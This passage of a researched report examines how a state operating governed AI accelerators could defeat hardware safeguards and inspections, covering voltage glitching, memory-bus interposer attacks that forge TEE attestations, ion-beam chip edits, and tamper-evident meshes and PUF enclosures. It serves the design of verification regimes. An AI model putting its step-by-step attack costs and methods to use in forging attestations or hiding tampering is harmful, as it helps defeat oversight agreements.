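AMD builds a small separate processor into its server chips to check firmware and sign attestations. In 2021, Robert Buhren and colleagues disturbed its supply voltage during start-up so that it accepted firmware they had altered. On three generations of AMD's processor designs, they could then extract the secret seeds from which the chip derives its signing keys. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, summarise that work and note that such fault injection typically requires opening the server's case. Wiring on the board might leave solder marks, but the attacker does not need to open the processor itself.

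Shen and Qin then obtained the seed using only software on EPYC Milan, a server processor that AMD launched in 2021. With it they could forge attestation reports for any firmware version, including versions AMD had not yet released. Both of their methods permanently blow fuses, which are one-way switches inside the chip, so even the software attack makes a lasting physical change. A voltage glitch may make none. Inspectors who looked for traces only after finding signs of physical access would miss the blown fuses.

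The first step of Shen and Qin's attack exploited a flaw that AMD had acknowledged in a 2021 security bulletin without giving technical details. They were the first to publish a working exploit, about four and a half years later. A state laboratory could have found one sooner and kept it secret, so the publication date is weak evidence of when an operator could have started using one.

### Reading a chip through its back

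Silicon is transparent to some infrared light, so an engineer can observe working transistors through the back of the chip. The light reflected from a transistor changes slightly with its voltage, so a focused beam can reveal the values a circuit is handling. Chip makers use this to find faults. In *Hardware Design and Security in the Era of Chiplets and LLMs*, Knechtel, Sinanoglu and colleagues (2026) class this technique, called electro-optical probing, as semi-invasive and list it among the ways to read secrets from logic and memory.

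A laser attack needs access to the back of the silicon, which could be easier to get on an AI accelerator than on the RP2350. Manufacturers generally mount large processors face down, so the back of the silicon lies directly under the heat sink or a metal lid. The operator might have to thin the silicon, which would leave a permanent mark, but would not have to grind through a plastic package first. Small transistors make the attack harder, because infrared light cannot separate features much smaller than its wavelength. The laser experiments that Liu and colleagues describe went down to 45-nanometre chips, where single-bit faults were possible with some limitations. Current accelerators use far denser processes.

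### WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail

Three attacks from the autumn of 2025 targeted trusted execution environments (TEEs) without needing access to the silicon. A TEE is a protected area of a processor that the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read or change. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) explains that a TEE can also attest that it ran the code the customer wanted. An inspector might rely on such an attestation to learn what a server full of governed chips had been running.

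All three attacks use an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a server's memory module and its socket. Server TEEs encrypt data before sending it to memory, but the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted text. Someone watching the connection can therefore recognise repeated values without decrypting them directly.

Battering RAM, an attack from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, used an interposer that cost less than 50 euros to manipulate signals and reach memory that should have been off limits. KU Leuven said that anyone with physical access to the motherboard could carry out the attack "without leaving any trace". Its announcement does not describe a forensic test, but the claim is plausible because memory modules sit in sockets made for replacement, and a little wear would look like maintenance.

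WireTap, an attack from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, only recorded signals. The Hacker News (2025) put the cost of its equipment at about $1,000, including the logic analyser. The attack extracted a machine's attestation key within 45 minutes, according to SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion*. Both attacks worked on servers with DDR4, an older generation of memory, so an operator with newer machines could still have hoped to be safe.

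In October 2025, *TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, extended the WireTap attack to DDR5, the memory in current servers. The equipment again cost less than $1,000, whereas earlier work had put the price of such a set-up at around $170,000. The team bought parts second-hand and built the interposer with only tweezers and simple soldering irons. The attacker also has to control the server's operating system, but an operator attacking its own machine already does.

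The team built a dictionary that matched encrypted values to known ones. When the processor signed something, they looked up the values it fetched from memory and reconstructed the signing key from that single operation. The machine was fully updated, and Intel's attestation service rated it as trusted. With the key, the team could sign attestations for software that was running without any protection.

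They then tested what an attacker could do with the forged statements in practice. On BuilderNet, a system that assembles blocks for the Ethereum blockchain, a dishonest operator could read secret settings and trade ahead of users without detection. On the Secret network, they instead extracted a node's own key, which gave them the master key that protects the whole network's data. On AMD's latest server processors, they recovered signing keys from a protected virtual machine, despite a recent AMD feature meant to hide encrypted memory from the operator.

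The result most relevant to governed chips involved Nvidia's Confidential Computing, which extends TEE protection to GPUs. According to Intel's documentation, a GPU is not a complete TEE on its own and relies on the server's main processor to establish trust in it. Once the team could forge the processor's part, they presented an attestation from a GPU in a different computer as if it came from their own GPU. Two applications, one of them a front end for a language model, then passed Nvidia's attestation while running with no TEE protection.

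The team used a genuine attestation from the other computer and did not extract a key from an Nvidia chip, so the GPU itself was not broken. An interposer would be hard to fit to an H100's own memory, which shares a package with the processor and has no socket. This particular attack would defeat a safeguard that relied on the server to report which GPU was present or what software was running, but not one inside the accelerator that counted operations and signed the total with its own key.

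### "Out of scope"

Neither Intel nor AMD promised a fix. Intel said in *TEE.fail* (2025) that the research did not change its earlier position that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. AMD gave the same reason for not planning mitigations in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel indicated that no microcode update could repair the memory encryption in existing processors.

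Manufacturers have a respectable defence for leaving physical attacks outside the threat model. A cloud customer typically wants protection from other customers, malicious software and rogue administrators, and trusts the cloud company to keep intruders out of its buildings. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's technology, argues that the interposer attacks "confirm rather than refute" that decision. On this view, the designers were right not to promise protection that the hardware could not deliver.

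That defence fails for a governed chip because the party guarding the building is also the party under inspection. An agreement that relied on the manufacturers' attestations would be using them for a purpose the manufacturers have expressly ruled out.

The weakness also results from a choice to favour memory capacity and speed over protection. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel's earlier design for personal computers protected memory better but could encrypt only 512 megabytes, whereas the server version can encrypt a terabyte. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a general trend towards TEEs with very low overhead, even when this weakens resistance to physical attack. The parties to a state-backed agreement might accept slower memory in return for better protection, but somebody would first have to design and manufacture the processors. In *TEE Anchor*, Sakurai (2026) considers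 it unrealistic to wait for a robust hardware fix.

### What removing the interposer does not undo

After the operator removes the interposer and reinstalls the memory module, the server is as it was before, with an undamaged processor, the approved firmware and the attestation key in place. But the operator still has a copy of the key and can keep forging attestations without touching the hardware again.

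Tampering and restoration therefore need to be done only once. Suppose the fleet of 10,000 governed chips sits in 1,250 eight-chip servers, one key per server is enough, and each extraction takes 45 minutes, as WireTap's did. One interposer in constant use would get through the fleet in 39 days. Ten, costing about $10,000 in total, would take four days. A press account quoted in Briefly's *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* calls TEE.fail a "three-minute attack", which would shorten the work further. Nobody has attempted this on such a scale, and stopping so many servers might attract attention.

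The operator would need most of those keys, because a stolen key can be used to attest only for the machine it came from. Sakurai explains that the manufacturer's certificate ties each attestation key to the unique identity of its processor. If inspectors have a register of the processors and expect 1,250 different identities, an operator cannot attest for all of them with one key.

After those four days, the tampering time for any later round is the time it takes to start an unprotected program, and the restoration time is the time it takes to stop it. Both could be seconds or minutes, so no practical inspection interval would satisfy T ≤ a + r for a safeguard that depends on these attestations. Inspectors who arrived during the four days might find an interposer in a server, but if they came a month later, they would have to catch the unauthorised program while it was running or find evidence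 of it outside the attestations.

### Revoking a copied key

Manufacturers usually respond to a stolen key by revoking it, which means putting it on a public list so that verifiers stop accepting its signatures. This works well when the theft is discovered, for instance because the thief uses the key from an unexpected place. Here the thief is the key's lawful holder, and uses it in the building where it belongs to sign statements that look like the ones inspectors expect. Neither the signature nor the hardware shows that a second copy of the key exists.

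Even a known theft takes time to deal with. Sakurai notes that somebody has to report the compromised machine to the manufacturer, which may then be slow to update its list. Sakurai proposes letting the organisation that manages the machine withdraw its own endorsement immediately, but that would help inspectors only if the organisation had not copied the key itself.

Inspectors could instead assume that every key has been stolen after a certain time and require regular replacement. This would at least make the operator repeat the extraction, provided that it could not derive the new key from the secret it already has. Sakurai reports that attestation keys change with each update of the processor's trusted firmware and settings. If updates came every 90 days, an operator with ten interposers would have to spend four days of each interval extracting the new keys, and inspectors would have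 a chance to catch it doing so each time.

Replacing a chip's keys fails if the attacker has copied the root secret from which the chip derives them all. AMD's design passes a secret seed repeatedly through a one-way function, so that a key for old firmware cannot be used to calculate one for newer firmware. Shen and Qin extracted the original seed, which let them calculate every later key in advance. An operator who did the same would already know the new key that an update gave the chip.

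The strictest course is to revoke the keys of every processor that a suspected operator has had physical access to, which would certainly include any copied key. But under an inspection agreement the operator always has that access, so the whole fleet's keys would be revoked from the first day and inspectors would have no attestations to check.

### Keeping the operator away from the machine

Most responses since TEE.fail try to establish who controls the machine. In Sakurai's system, TEE Anchor, an organisation signs a certificate for the identity of each of its processors, and a verifier accepts an attestation only if the identities match. The extra check takes a few milliseconds. Intel has proposed a similar scheme, Platform Ownership Endorsements, in which a machine's owner vouches for it. Sakurai's main objection is that the scheme covers only Intel's TEEs.

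Both schemes protect customers against a stranger impersonating a reputable cloud company. Sakurai explicitly excludes attackers with physical access to the organisation's own machines, but in an inspection agreement the operator would be vouching for itself.

A registry run by several independent organisations comes closer to what inspectors need. The Proof of Cloud Alliance records which processor is at which location. According to Sakurai, its registration measures include physical witnessing by members and tamper-evident radio tags. Adding a machine takes a majority vote. Sakurai considers this more burdensome than signing one's own certificates, but it means that someone other than the machine's owner makes the judgement. The registry still shows only where a processor is, so it would not help if the people at that location were attaching interposers.

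*Attestable Audit* (2026) draws the more direct conclusion that a party with an incentive to cheat should not have physical access to the attesting machine. Its system checks properties of private software without disclosing the software, and the paper recommends that a neutral third party host the machines that run the checks. The same arrangement for governed chips would put the accelerators, or at least the servers that attest to them, on premises the operator could not enter alone. That might suit a company that already rents its computing, but a state that had agreed only to periodic inspections would be giving up much more.

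### Detectors, repeated checks and many security blocks

A chip can also make faults harder to inject, commonly by repeating a critical check so that a single disturbance cannot defeat it. The RP2350 did this when reading its security settings, by also reading a known value and checking the result. Cullen's attack worked because a power cut at the right moment left that known value in place of the real settings. Random delays make a glitch harder to time, but Hextree found that an attacker could measure the RP2350's delays through a side channel.

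Inspections also have to check a chip after start-up, because an attack can begin while it is running. AMD and Intel responded to BadRAM, a 2024 attack by the team behind Battering RAM, with software fixes that included a search for duplicated memory addresses at start-up. Shen and Qin describe how Battering RAM evaded this search by creating the duplicates while the machine was running.

Petrie's security blocks are a stronger form of repetition, since a chip has thousands of them and each could run its check at a random time. Every block's usage allowance also returns to zero when the chip loses power, so a failed attempt that crashed the chip would erase the attacker's progress on the other blocks. Petrie suggests adding glitch detectors that also reset the allowance.

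The main version of the design also holds no secret that a side-channel attack could extract, because each block needs only the authority's public key to check a licence. Safeguards that report on a chip's use, rather than limit it, lack this advantage because they must sign their reports with a private key that somebody might copy.

To an inspector, a permanent record of a failed attack matters more than stopping the attack at the time. Raspberry Pi describes detectors that halt the chip, and Petrie describes detectors that make it request a new licence, but neither describes a lasting record in the chip. In Petrie's scheme, an unusual number of licence requests might alert the authority, but an ordinary restart has the same effect on the allowance as a detected attack.

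Even a poor detector could be useful if its detections are recorded permanently. Suppose it detects only 5 per cent of glitches and an attacker needs 70 attempts. If the attempts are independent, it would record three or four of them on average, and the chance of recording at least one is about 97 per cent.

Inspectors might still be able to tell these from false alarms. If every chip in a fleet of 10,000 had one false alarm in ten years, inspectors would find about 250 in each 90-day interval, far too many to treat as violations. But three on the same chip in one interval would occur by chance only about once in ten years anywhere in the fleet, if the alarms were independent. A faulty power supply could set off repeated alarms on one chip, so inspectors would have to examine the supply before accusing anyone.

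The record would have to be impossible for the operator to erase, and the detector would have to respond to the attack method used. A glitch that works the first time would escape this detector 95% of the time. Hextree's electromagnetic pulses did not trigger the RP2350's detectors, so a permanent log of their detections would have stayed empty.

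## Physical changes to chips and boards and the marks they leave

An operator that cannot bypass a safeguard with a brief fault or a copied key may have to change the hardware itself by replacing a part, rewiring a board or cutting a connection inside the chip. It can fully reverse some of these changes but can only make others look reversed. It can restore less of the original hardware after a deeper change.

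### From the circuit board to the silicon

The easiest parts to change are those in sockets, such as memory modules, network cards and storage drives. The operator runs the machine with a modified substitute and puts the original back before the inspection. Since nobody has altered the original, it shows at most slight wear on its contacts. One retrofit that Petrie and Aarne consider is a guarantee processor on a plug-in card. An operator could swap it out this way unless the accelerator could run only with that particular card.

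Soldered parts take more skill, but a technician can melt the solder to remove a part and later solder it back on. The work tends to leave residue from flux (a chemical that helps solder flow), joints that differ in shape from the factory's, and sometimes a scorched board or lifted copper. A careful technician can clean off the flux but will find it harder to imitate a machine-made joint.

Firms already do this kind of work on AI accelerators commercially. BNN Bloomberg's *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025) describes about a dozen firms that repair chips the United States does not allow China to buy. One repairs up to 500 a month and charges $1,400 to $2,800 for each. At that rate, one workshop would take 20 months to process 10,000 chips, at a cost of $14 million to $28 million. But making the same alteration on every board should be quicker than diagnosing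 hundreds of different faults, and a state could run several workshops.

The package is the casing that holds the silicon and connects it to the board. On many small chips it is moulded plastic, which nobody can put back after removing it. Fresh resin can fill the gap but leaves a join. Opening a package can also destroy the chip (*Physical Fault Injection and Side-Channel Attacks on Mobile Devices*, 2021). If a large accelerator has bare silicon under its heat sink, that silicon breaks easily. Shilov, in *Underground China repair shops thrive servicing illicit Nvidia GPUs*, lists cracked silicon among the faults that repairers cannot fix.

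Most of a chip's thickness is plain silicon that supports the circuits on its face. An attacker can reach the circuits from behind by removing some of this silicon, and the chip can keep working, but nobody can grow the silicon back. A filler might hide a local hollow from the naked eye, but uniform thinning across the whole surface could be harder to spot. Manufacturers already thin and polish the silicon in some packages to improve cooling (Huang, 2023, *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon*), so an inspector would need to know the chip's original thickness.

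Probing means touching a wire inside a working chip to read the signal on it. According to *Defense-in-Depth* (2019), attackers usually need a focused ion beam to reach the wires, and they can also approach from the back of the chip. The hole they make is permanent.

A focused ion beam can also change the circuit. It fires charged atoms, usually gallium, at a tiny spot to cut material away, and with suitable gases it can deposit metal or insulator. Chip designers use it to test corrections before paying for a new production run. *Fundamentals of Circuit Edit* (Akerson, 2023) describes how operators uncover the wiring, change it and reseal the surface. Someone could use the same tool to disconnect a safeguard and later reconnect it.

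The second edit would restore the circuit's function but not its original material. Deposited tungsten or platinum would replace the copper, filler would replace the silicon, and some of the beam's ions would remain in the surface. *Roadmap for focused ion beam technologies* (2023) reports that engineers noticed these leftover ions early on, when they repaired chip-printing masks with ion beams and the ions stained the masks. However, an inspector cannot count on finding gallium ions, because some machines use helium or neon instead, which *Defect Localization and Nanofabrication for Conductive Structures with Voltage Contrast* describes as doing very little damage.

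An edited chip may also pass every functional test. When Intel demonstrated its i486 processor at a trade show in 1989, the chips ran several operating systems. *Focused Ion Beam Circuit Edit* reports that each had undergone a major ion-beam edit and would not have worked without it. More recently, *Electrical characterization of circuit edit workflow using high and low energy FIB* reported only minor shifts in component behaviour after edits through the back of a chip.

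Deeper changes to the hardware are harder to reverse because of how manufacturers make the parts. They solder separate components onto a board, so a technician can melt the joints and repeat the last steps of assembly. But they build chips layer by layer across a whole wafer, and nobody can repeat a manufacturing step on a single spot of a finished chip.

However, a repair only has to pass the inspection. If inspectors read serial numbers and glance at the heat sinks, a chip with a hole in its back will pass unrepaired. The restoration time r is then zero, and the operator can leave the alteration in place permanently, provided that the safeguard still appears to work when inspectors test it.

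### What inspectors can see

Inspection methods vary widely in cost and in how much detail they reveal. The costs below assume $100 an hour for staff and equipment, and the figures for photographs, bench X-rays and cross-sections are rough estimates.

| Method | Finest detail | Time | Cost per chip | Can the chip return to service? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison with earlier photographs | About 10 microns | Minutes | Under $50 | Yes |
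| Bench X-ray | A few microns | Minutes | Under $50 | Yes |
| Infrared image through the silicon | 1 to 2 microns | Seconds per image, plus removal of the heat sink | Under $50 | Yes |
| X-ray at a synchrotron | 4 nanometres | 40 hours for a speck | Impractical for a whole chip | In principle |
| Electron microscopy | Nanometres | 12 to 50 hours per square millimetre | $1 million to $4 million for a whole H100 | No |
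| Cross-section | Nanometres | Hours per cut | Hundreds of dollars or more, plus the chip | No |

Photographs and bench X-rays are suited to inspecting the board. Ordinary X-rays pass almost straight through silicon, so they show solder joints and the chip's outline but little of its circuits. Infrared light is more useful for seeing the circuits. Huang removed the infrared filter from a digital camera and photographed circuits through the back of chips that were still on their boards. Blocks of memory were clear, but individual logic gates were too small to make out.

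That resolution may still be good enough to catch a nanometre-scale edit, because the inspector only has to find the larger hollow dug to reach it. *Single digit nm Circuit Edit* (2020), by EAG Laboratories, which sells circuit editing, shows an operator opening a large area and then cutting smaller windows inside it. A hollow 50 microns wide would span about 30 pixels in one of Huang's images. But Huang designed the method to find circuitry added during manufacture and did not test it on refilled hollows. The method also requires the back of the silicon to be bare. *ZTEE*, an essay from the blockchain research company Flashbots, points out that this rules out common protective coatings and meshes.

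Only X-rays from a synchrotron, a particle accelerator the size of a large building, can show individual transistors without destroying the chip. Physics Today's *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips* (2024) reports a resolution of 4 nanometres in a volume only a few microns across. The image took 40 hours of data, which the researchers hoped to cut to one hour after an upgrade. The same group (Aidukas, Phillips and colleagues, 2025) acknowledged in *High-resolution, Data-driven 3D X-ray Imaging of Microchips using Ptychography* that such methods are too slow for large-scale inspection and that the radiation can damage the sample. The chip would also have to travel to the synchrotron and back, and someone could tamper with it on the way.

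Electron microscopy is more practical but destroys the chip. In *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, Puschner, Moos and colleagues tested how well it finds small changes. One team made ten changes to the design files of each of four chips, so that the files no longer matched the real chips. The other team removed the silicon from the back of each chip, photographed the lowest layer of circuits and looked for mismatches. It found 37 of the 40 changes. The three it missed were all on the most advanced chip, a 28-nanometre design, which also produced 360 false alarms.

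Photographing one or two square millimetres of each chip took 23 to 53 hours. An H100 has about 800 square millimetres of silicon, so one microscope would need between one and five years at the same pace, and the H100's circuits are much finer. Starting with a coarse search would save most of that time. The University of Florida's *Lecture 11 Trojan Scanner* (2021) gives imaging times for a chip 1.5 millimetres square, from a few minutes at coarse settings to almost 31 days at the finest.

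Even the slow search would miss some changes. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, re-examined the same images and found that all four chips had pairs of logic cells that do different things but look alike from the back of the chip. Most pairs were opposites, such as a cell that passes a signal on and one that inverts it. Swapping them requires access to the design files or the factory, so an operator could not do it to a finished chip.

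An accused operator could also dispute the evidence from a destroyed chip. Flashbots notes that nothing in an electron-microscope image ties it to a particular device, and worries that somebody could frame a manufacturer. Inspectors would have to record the chip's identity and then dissect it with both parties watching.

### Ion beams against leading chips

Petrie argues that AI accelerators made on processes below 7 nanometres have features finer than most common gallium ion-beam tools can resolve. Engineers at Intel have described the same gap. In *Circuit Edit Nanomachining Study using Ne+ & He+ Focused Ion Beam*, Livengood and Tan (2014) calculated that chip features had shrunk 36-fold over more than twenty years, while ion-beam tools had improved about sixfold. In *He+ and Ne+ Ion Beam Resolution Dependency on Beam Energy*, Ali, Tan and colleagues (2018) presented neon beams as a supplement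 where gallium was falling behind.

Commercial laboratories have nevertheless continued to edit chips. EAG Laboratories reports edits on 7-nanometre chips that took hours and cost hundreds or thousands of dollars, and says it can repeat a proven edit on hundreds of devices. The company has an interest in promoting its service, but the conference paper on edits through the back of a chip also includes a 7-nanometre case.

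The names of manufacturing processes also make the features sound smaller than they are. Flashbots gives the spacing on a "2-nanometre" process as 45 nanometres between gates and 20 between wires. The smallest hole that EAG's equipment can make directly is 100 nanometres across, wide enough to hit five such wires at once. Its operators therefore rely on special techniques and on finding a spot with enough clearance. Putting security circuits right next to essential ones, as Petrie advises, would deny an attacker that clearance.

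A state need not rely on commonly available tools. IARPA, which funds research for American intelligence agencies, set up a programme to develop circuit-editing tools for 22-nanometre chips and then 11-nanometre ones, so that the government could keep pace with the industry. Those sizes were goals, and the industry has since moved to smaller ones, but the programme shows that a government will pay for better tools when it needs them. The resolution of editing tools therefore limits how many actors could edit a leading chip, but probably does not exclude a state.

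The number of edits an attacker would need is a much better defence. At an hour per edit, one machine would take about seven months per chip to disable 5,000 of Petrie's security blocks. Akerson warns that even experts do not succeed every time. If 99.9 per cent of edits succeeded and any failure ruined the chip, fewer than one chip in a hundred would survive all 5,000.

Ansari's claim that such work does not scale to thousands of chips is weaker for a safeguard that one edit can defeat. If each edit takes eight hours, a hundred machines working round the clock could alter 10,000 chips in 33 days. At $2,000 an edit, this would cost $20 million, compared with $450 million to $530 million for the chips themselves at the Chinese black-market prices in TechSpot's *China sees surge in Nvidia AI chip repair businesses despite export bans*. Buying the machines might add several hundred million dollars,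 and experienced operators are scarce, so a state might prefer to smuggle in chips that never had a safeguard. If it could not get them, it could still afford the editing.

Hiding the edits would be harder than paying for them. If a tenth of the edits failed in a fleet of 10,000 accelerators, the operator would have 1,000 dead ones to explain. The other 9,000 would have permanent holes in the backs of their chips, and inspectors might need to look under only one or two heat sinks to find a hole. Ansari expects inspections, cross-sections or inconsistencies in the chip register to expose a state that attacks its own chips. That expectation is reasonable for ion-beam editing of a whole fleet, as long as inspectors remove some heat sinks.

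### Repairs and baseline images

Tampering is harder to detect on boards, because honest repairs leave the same marks. Repairers and other industry sources told BNN Bloomberg that an Nvidia GPU generally lasts two to five years before it needs repair. At that rate, a fleet of 10,000 would need roughly 500 to 1,200 repairs in every 90-day interval. These sources see heavily used chips that lack Nvidia's support, so a well-run data centre may need fewer repairs. Inspectors would still find fresh solder and disturbed heat sinks on every visit. If they treated those marks as signs of tampering, false alarms would be common, and Petrie and Aarne want them to be rare.

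At the same repair rate, an operator could pass off the 1,000 chips that an ion-beam project ruined as ordinary failures. To prevent this, an agreement could require the operator to keep every failed chip for inspectors to examine. It could also forbid soldering and have the manufacturer replace faulty boards, as Nvidia usually does under its three-year warranty. Any new solder would then be suspicious, but the operator would pay heavily for replacements once the warranty ran out.

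If repairs are to continue, inspectors need baseline images to tell old marks from new ones. Before a chip enters service, they would photograph both sides of its board, X-ray the solder joints and take an infrared picture of the silicon, and each party would keep a copy. On later visits they would compare the chip with these images, so they would need to judge only whether a joint has changed, not whether it looks suspicious. After each permitted repair they would take new images, and the operator would hand over the replaced parts. The operator would have to explain any change without a matching repair record.

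Comparisons can raise false alarms too. In the experiment by Puschner and colleagues, debris and dust affected only 161 of 3.4 million cells, but a person has to look at each affected cell. Inspectors would also have to repeat the original lighting and angle closely enough for software to match the pictures.

Comparing a chip with baseline images can't reveal changes made before those images were taken. A back door added at the factory would appear in both sets of images, so Petrie proposes taking apart and imaging a random sample of new chips. Inspectors would also have to take the baseline images before the operator received the hardware. Manufacturers may object to any such imaging, and Flashbots expects chip factories to resist the release of images that resemble their design files. A blurred infrared image reveals much less of the design than one from an electron microscope.

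Inspectors would probably photograph every board but take infrared images of only a sample. If removing the heat sink, taking the image and reassembling the unit takes 20 minutes per chip, five teams could examine 300 chips in two and a half working days. Examining all 10,000 would take them 83 working days, or about 116 calendar days, which is longer than the 90 days between visits. Each removal also carries a small risk of cracking the silicon, so inspecting the whole fleet every time would eventually destroy some chips.

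## Meshes, coatings and enclosures that cannot be rebuilt

A tamper-responsive enclosure could spare inspectors most of the work of removing heat sinks. Sensors in its walls detect a break-in, and a circuit then erases a secret key. Inspectors only need to have each chip sign a new message, which takes seconds and is impossible without the key. A valid signature is weaker evidence that the enclosure is intact if the sensors can miss small intrusions or the operator can copy the key.

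### A mesh, a battery and a key

Banks have used such enclosures for decades to protect the keys behind customers' PINs. Ross Anderson's textbook chapter *Tamper Resistance* describes early models in which the power supply to the key memory ran through switches on the lid. Opening the lid cut the power and erased the keys, because the memory held data only while it had power. An attacker could avoid the switches by cutting through the side of the case.

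A mesh covers the whole surface of the device with a flexible sheet of fine conducting tracks, which zigzag so close together that a drill is likely to cut one or connect two. A circuit inside keeps measuring the tracks' electrical resistance, which rises if a track is cut and falls if two are connected, or their capacitance (how much charge they hold at a given voltage). If a reading leaves the permitted range, the circuit overwrites the key or cuts the power to its memory. A battery powers the circuit and memory while the device is unplugged, so the key is also lost if the battery runs down.

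IBM's 4758, the leading commercial module of the early 2000s, had four overlapping patterns of tracks in a urethane sheet. IBM sealed the sheet in a chemically similar material, so an attacker cutting into it would have trouble finding the tracks.

The loss of the private key is a lasting trace because nobody can recreate that key. The device generates its own key pair when it enters service. The private key never leaves the protected memory, and inspectors register the matching public key. An operator who has broken in can patch the mesh, replace the battery and generate new keys, but signatures made with the new keys will fail verification against the registered public key. The restoration time r is therefore infinite. The operator can use the chip illicitly only once, for at most T − a, and inspectors can detect the tampering without having to recognise a skilled repair.

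This holds only if inspectors are careful about registering replacement keys. Batteries fail and sensors give false alarms, so an agreement needs some way to return innocent chips to service. If each chip averages one false alarm in twenty years, a fleet of 10,000 will have about 123 in every 90-day interval, give or take 11. If the operator deliberately opened an extra twenty chips, the increase would be hard to tell from chance. Inspectors would need to examine every chip that had lost its key before registering a new one.

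Temperature is the worst cause of false alarms, according to Anderson. Below about −20°C, the type of memory that holds the keys can keep its contents for several seconds without power, which may be long enough for someone to steal the keys. Better modules therefore have temperature alarms. But aircraft holds can get as cold as −40°C, and some modules that Anderson's group bought on eBay did not work when they arrived. Inspectors could avoid this problem by registering governed chips after delivery, but the mesh would then provide no evidence of what happened during shipping.

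### What attackers have managed

An engineer who services a module is harder to defend against than a burglar. Anderson describes how an engineer could disable the sensors on one visit and extract the keys on the next. The operator of a governed chip has the same repeated access. By about 2000, the better modules kept batteries and other replaceable parts separate from the core, which manufacturers sealed in hard epoxy.

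Epoxy by itself could be scraped away with patience, so in the 1980s IBM embedded loops of fine wire in it. Slow erosion could still expose those wires without breaking them. In 2018, Sergei Skorobogatov used acid to reach a live, battery-powered chip in a Vasco login device, which showed that a good laboratory could get past wires in epoxy. These attacks ruin the casing but leave the key in place. An inspector who asked only for a signature would miss them, so someone still has to look at the outside of the enclosure.

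Cutting the power does not always erase a key either. One security module had stored the same keys for so many years that they left an imprint on its memory. When the module was switched on again, about 90 per cent of the relevant bits returned to their old values, which was enough to recover the keys.

Anderson and his students tried to break the 4758 from 2000 to 2005 and never found a way through its hardware. They did find flaws in the banking software that most customers ran on it, which let someone with access to the host computer send a series of valid commands that made the module leak keys or PINs. The mesh stayed intact, so there was nothing for an inspector to find. A governed chip with a perfect enclosure would be just as vulnerable if there were a flaw in the commands its safeguard accepts.

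The American government certifies such modules under a standard called FIPS 140, which has four levels. From level 3 upwards, a module must detect physical attacks and erase its secrets (Staat, Tobisch and colleagues, *Anti-Tamper Radio*, 2021). Anderson found a huge gap between levels 3 and 4, and reports that experts could often break level 3 devices easily. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted four level 4 devices on sale, from IBM and a company called Private Machines, and knew of no public break of any of them. But the makers disclose little about their defences, so outsiders cannot compare the smallest hole each device would detect or how often it gives a false alarm.

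### An enclosure that supplies its own key

Batteries limit an enclosure's life and complicate shipping. *The Past, Present, and Future of Physical Security Enclosures* (2018) traces a move from battery-backed monitoring towards enclosures that are themselves physical unclonable functions (PUFs). These enclosures derive a key from random variation in their own material, so the device does not have to store it.

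*Secure Physical Enclosures from Covers with Tamper-Resistance* (Immler, Obermaier and colleagues, 2019) describes the best-documented design, a cover made from flexible circuit board. When the device starts, a circuit under the cover checks a fine mesh of electrodes for breaks and short circuits. It then measures the capacitances between the electrodes, which differ from one cover to the next because manufacturing varies slightly. After correcting these measurements for noise, the circuit converts them into a key that decrypts the device's stored secrets, including any signing key.

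While the device is off, the decryption key does not exist anywhere, so the device needs no battery to erase it. If someone drills through the cover, the capacitances change and the circuit derives the wrong key. The secrets remain in the device, but nobody can read them, and the device can no longer prove its identity. To undo the damage, the operator would have to rebuild the cover with the same random capacitances.

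Immler and colleagues drilled into their earlier prototype, B-TREPID (2018), with a 0.3-millimetre bit, and it lost its key. For the 2019 version, they gathered statistics on 115 covers and ran physical attacks and environmental tests. They aimed for security comparable to FIPS 140 level 3, which is a modest target if Anderson is right about that level.

Pim Tuyls and colleagues had applied the same principle to a single chip in 2006. They covered the chip with a coating full of randomly placed particles, and sensors in the chip's top layer measured the coating's capacitance. A coating on the front does not protect the back. Staat and colleagues cite a 2013 attack in which Clemens Helfmeier and others bypassed a chip's tamper detection by probing it through the back of the silicon.

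A batteryless enclosure also protects a device less well when the device is running than when it is switched off. Petrie and Aarne note that deriving the key might take seconds, whereas active sensors can respond in about a millisecond. While the chip is running, its secrets are already decrypted, so the enclosure would have to combine the PUF with continuous monitoring.

A recent variant would put the PUF inside the chip's package. *InterPUF* (Tashdid, Farheen and Rahman, 2026) uses the interposer, a base layer that connects several pieces of silicon. The circuit races signals along pairs of nearly identical routes, and the winners form the device's fingerprint. Periodic checks would reveal a route that tampering had slowed. The design takes up 0.23 per cent of the interposer's area and was 98 per cent reliable, but only in simulation. It would guard against rewiring between the pieces of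 silicon but would not detect a hole in the case.

### Why error correction leaves a margin

Measurements of the same cover vary because heat, humidity and ageing shift its capacitances, but a key with even one wrong bit is useless. The circuit therefore uses an error-correcting code, which stores extra data when the device enters service and later uses it to repair wrong values. The code does not distinguish errors caused by drilling from those caused by environmental changes.

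Suppose a cover yields 128 values and the code can repair up to 10 wrong ones. The designer chose 10 because heat and ageing can upset as many as 8. On a mild day only 2 are wrong. If an intruder drills a small hole that upsets another 5, the total is 7 and the device still derives the correct key. On the hottest day the total would be 13 and the device could not derive the key. In general, if the code repairs t errors and the conditions of the day cause e, an intruder can upset up to t − e more values and the device will still derive the key.

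The operator controls the air conditioning, so it can drill when e is lowest and keep the room cool afterwards. Inspectors could in principle counter this by warming the device to the top of its rated temperature range before requesting a signature. An intact cover would then have 8 errors and pass, while the drilled one would have 13 and fail. If unusual ageing made an untampered device fail, it would recover its key once it cooled, so the test would not destroy anything. The test would miss a hole that changed only one or two values.

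Garb, Xhemrishi and colleagues (2022), in *The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures*, designed a code to narrow this margin. It is meant to repair ordinary noise but leave someone who has damaged the cover with too little information to work out the key, whereas most codes repair as many errors as they can. In simulation, a cover with 240 bits of randomness gave 100 bits of security, so an attacker would still have about 10^30 possibilities to try. However, more than half of the randomness contributes nothing to security, so the cover needs many more measurements than one would expect from the length of the key.

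### Radio waves inside the case

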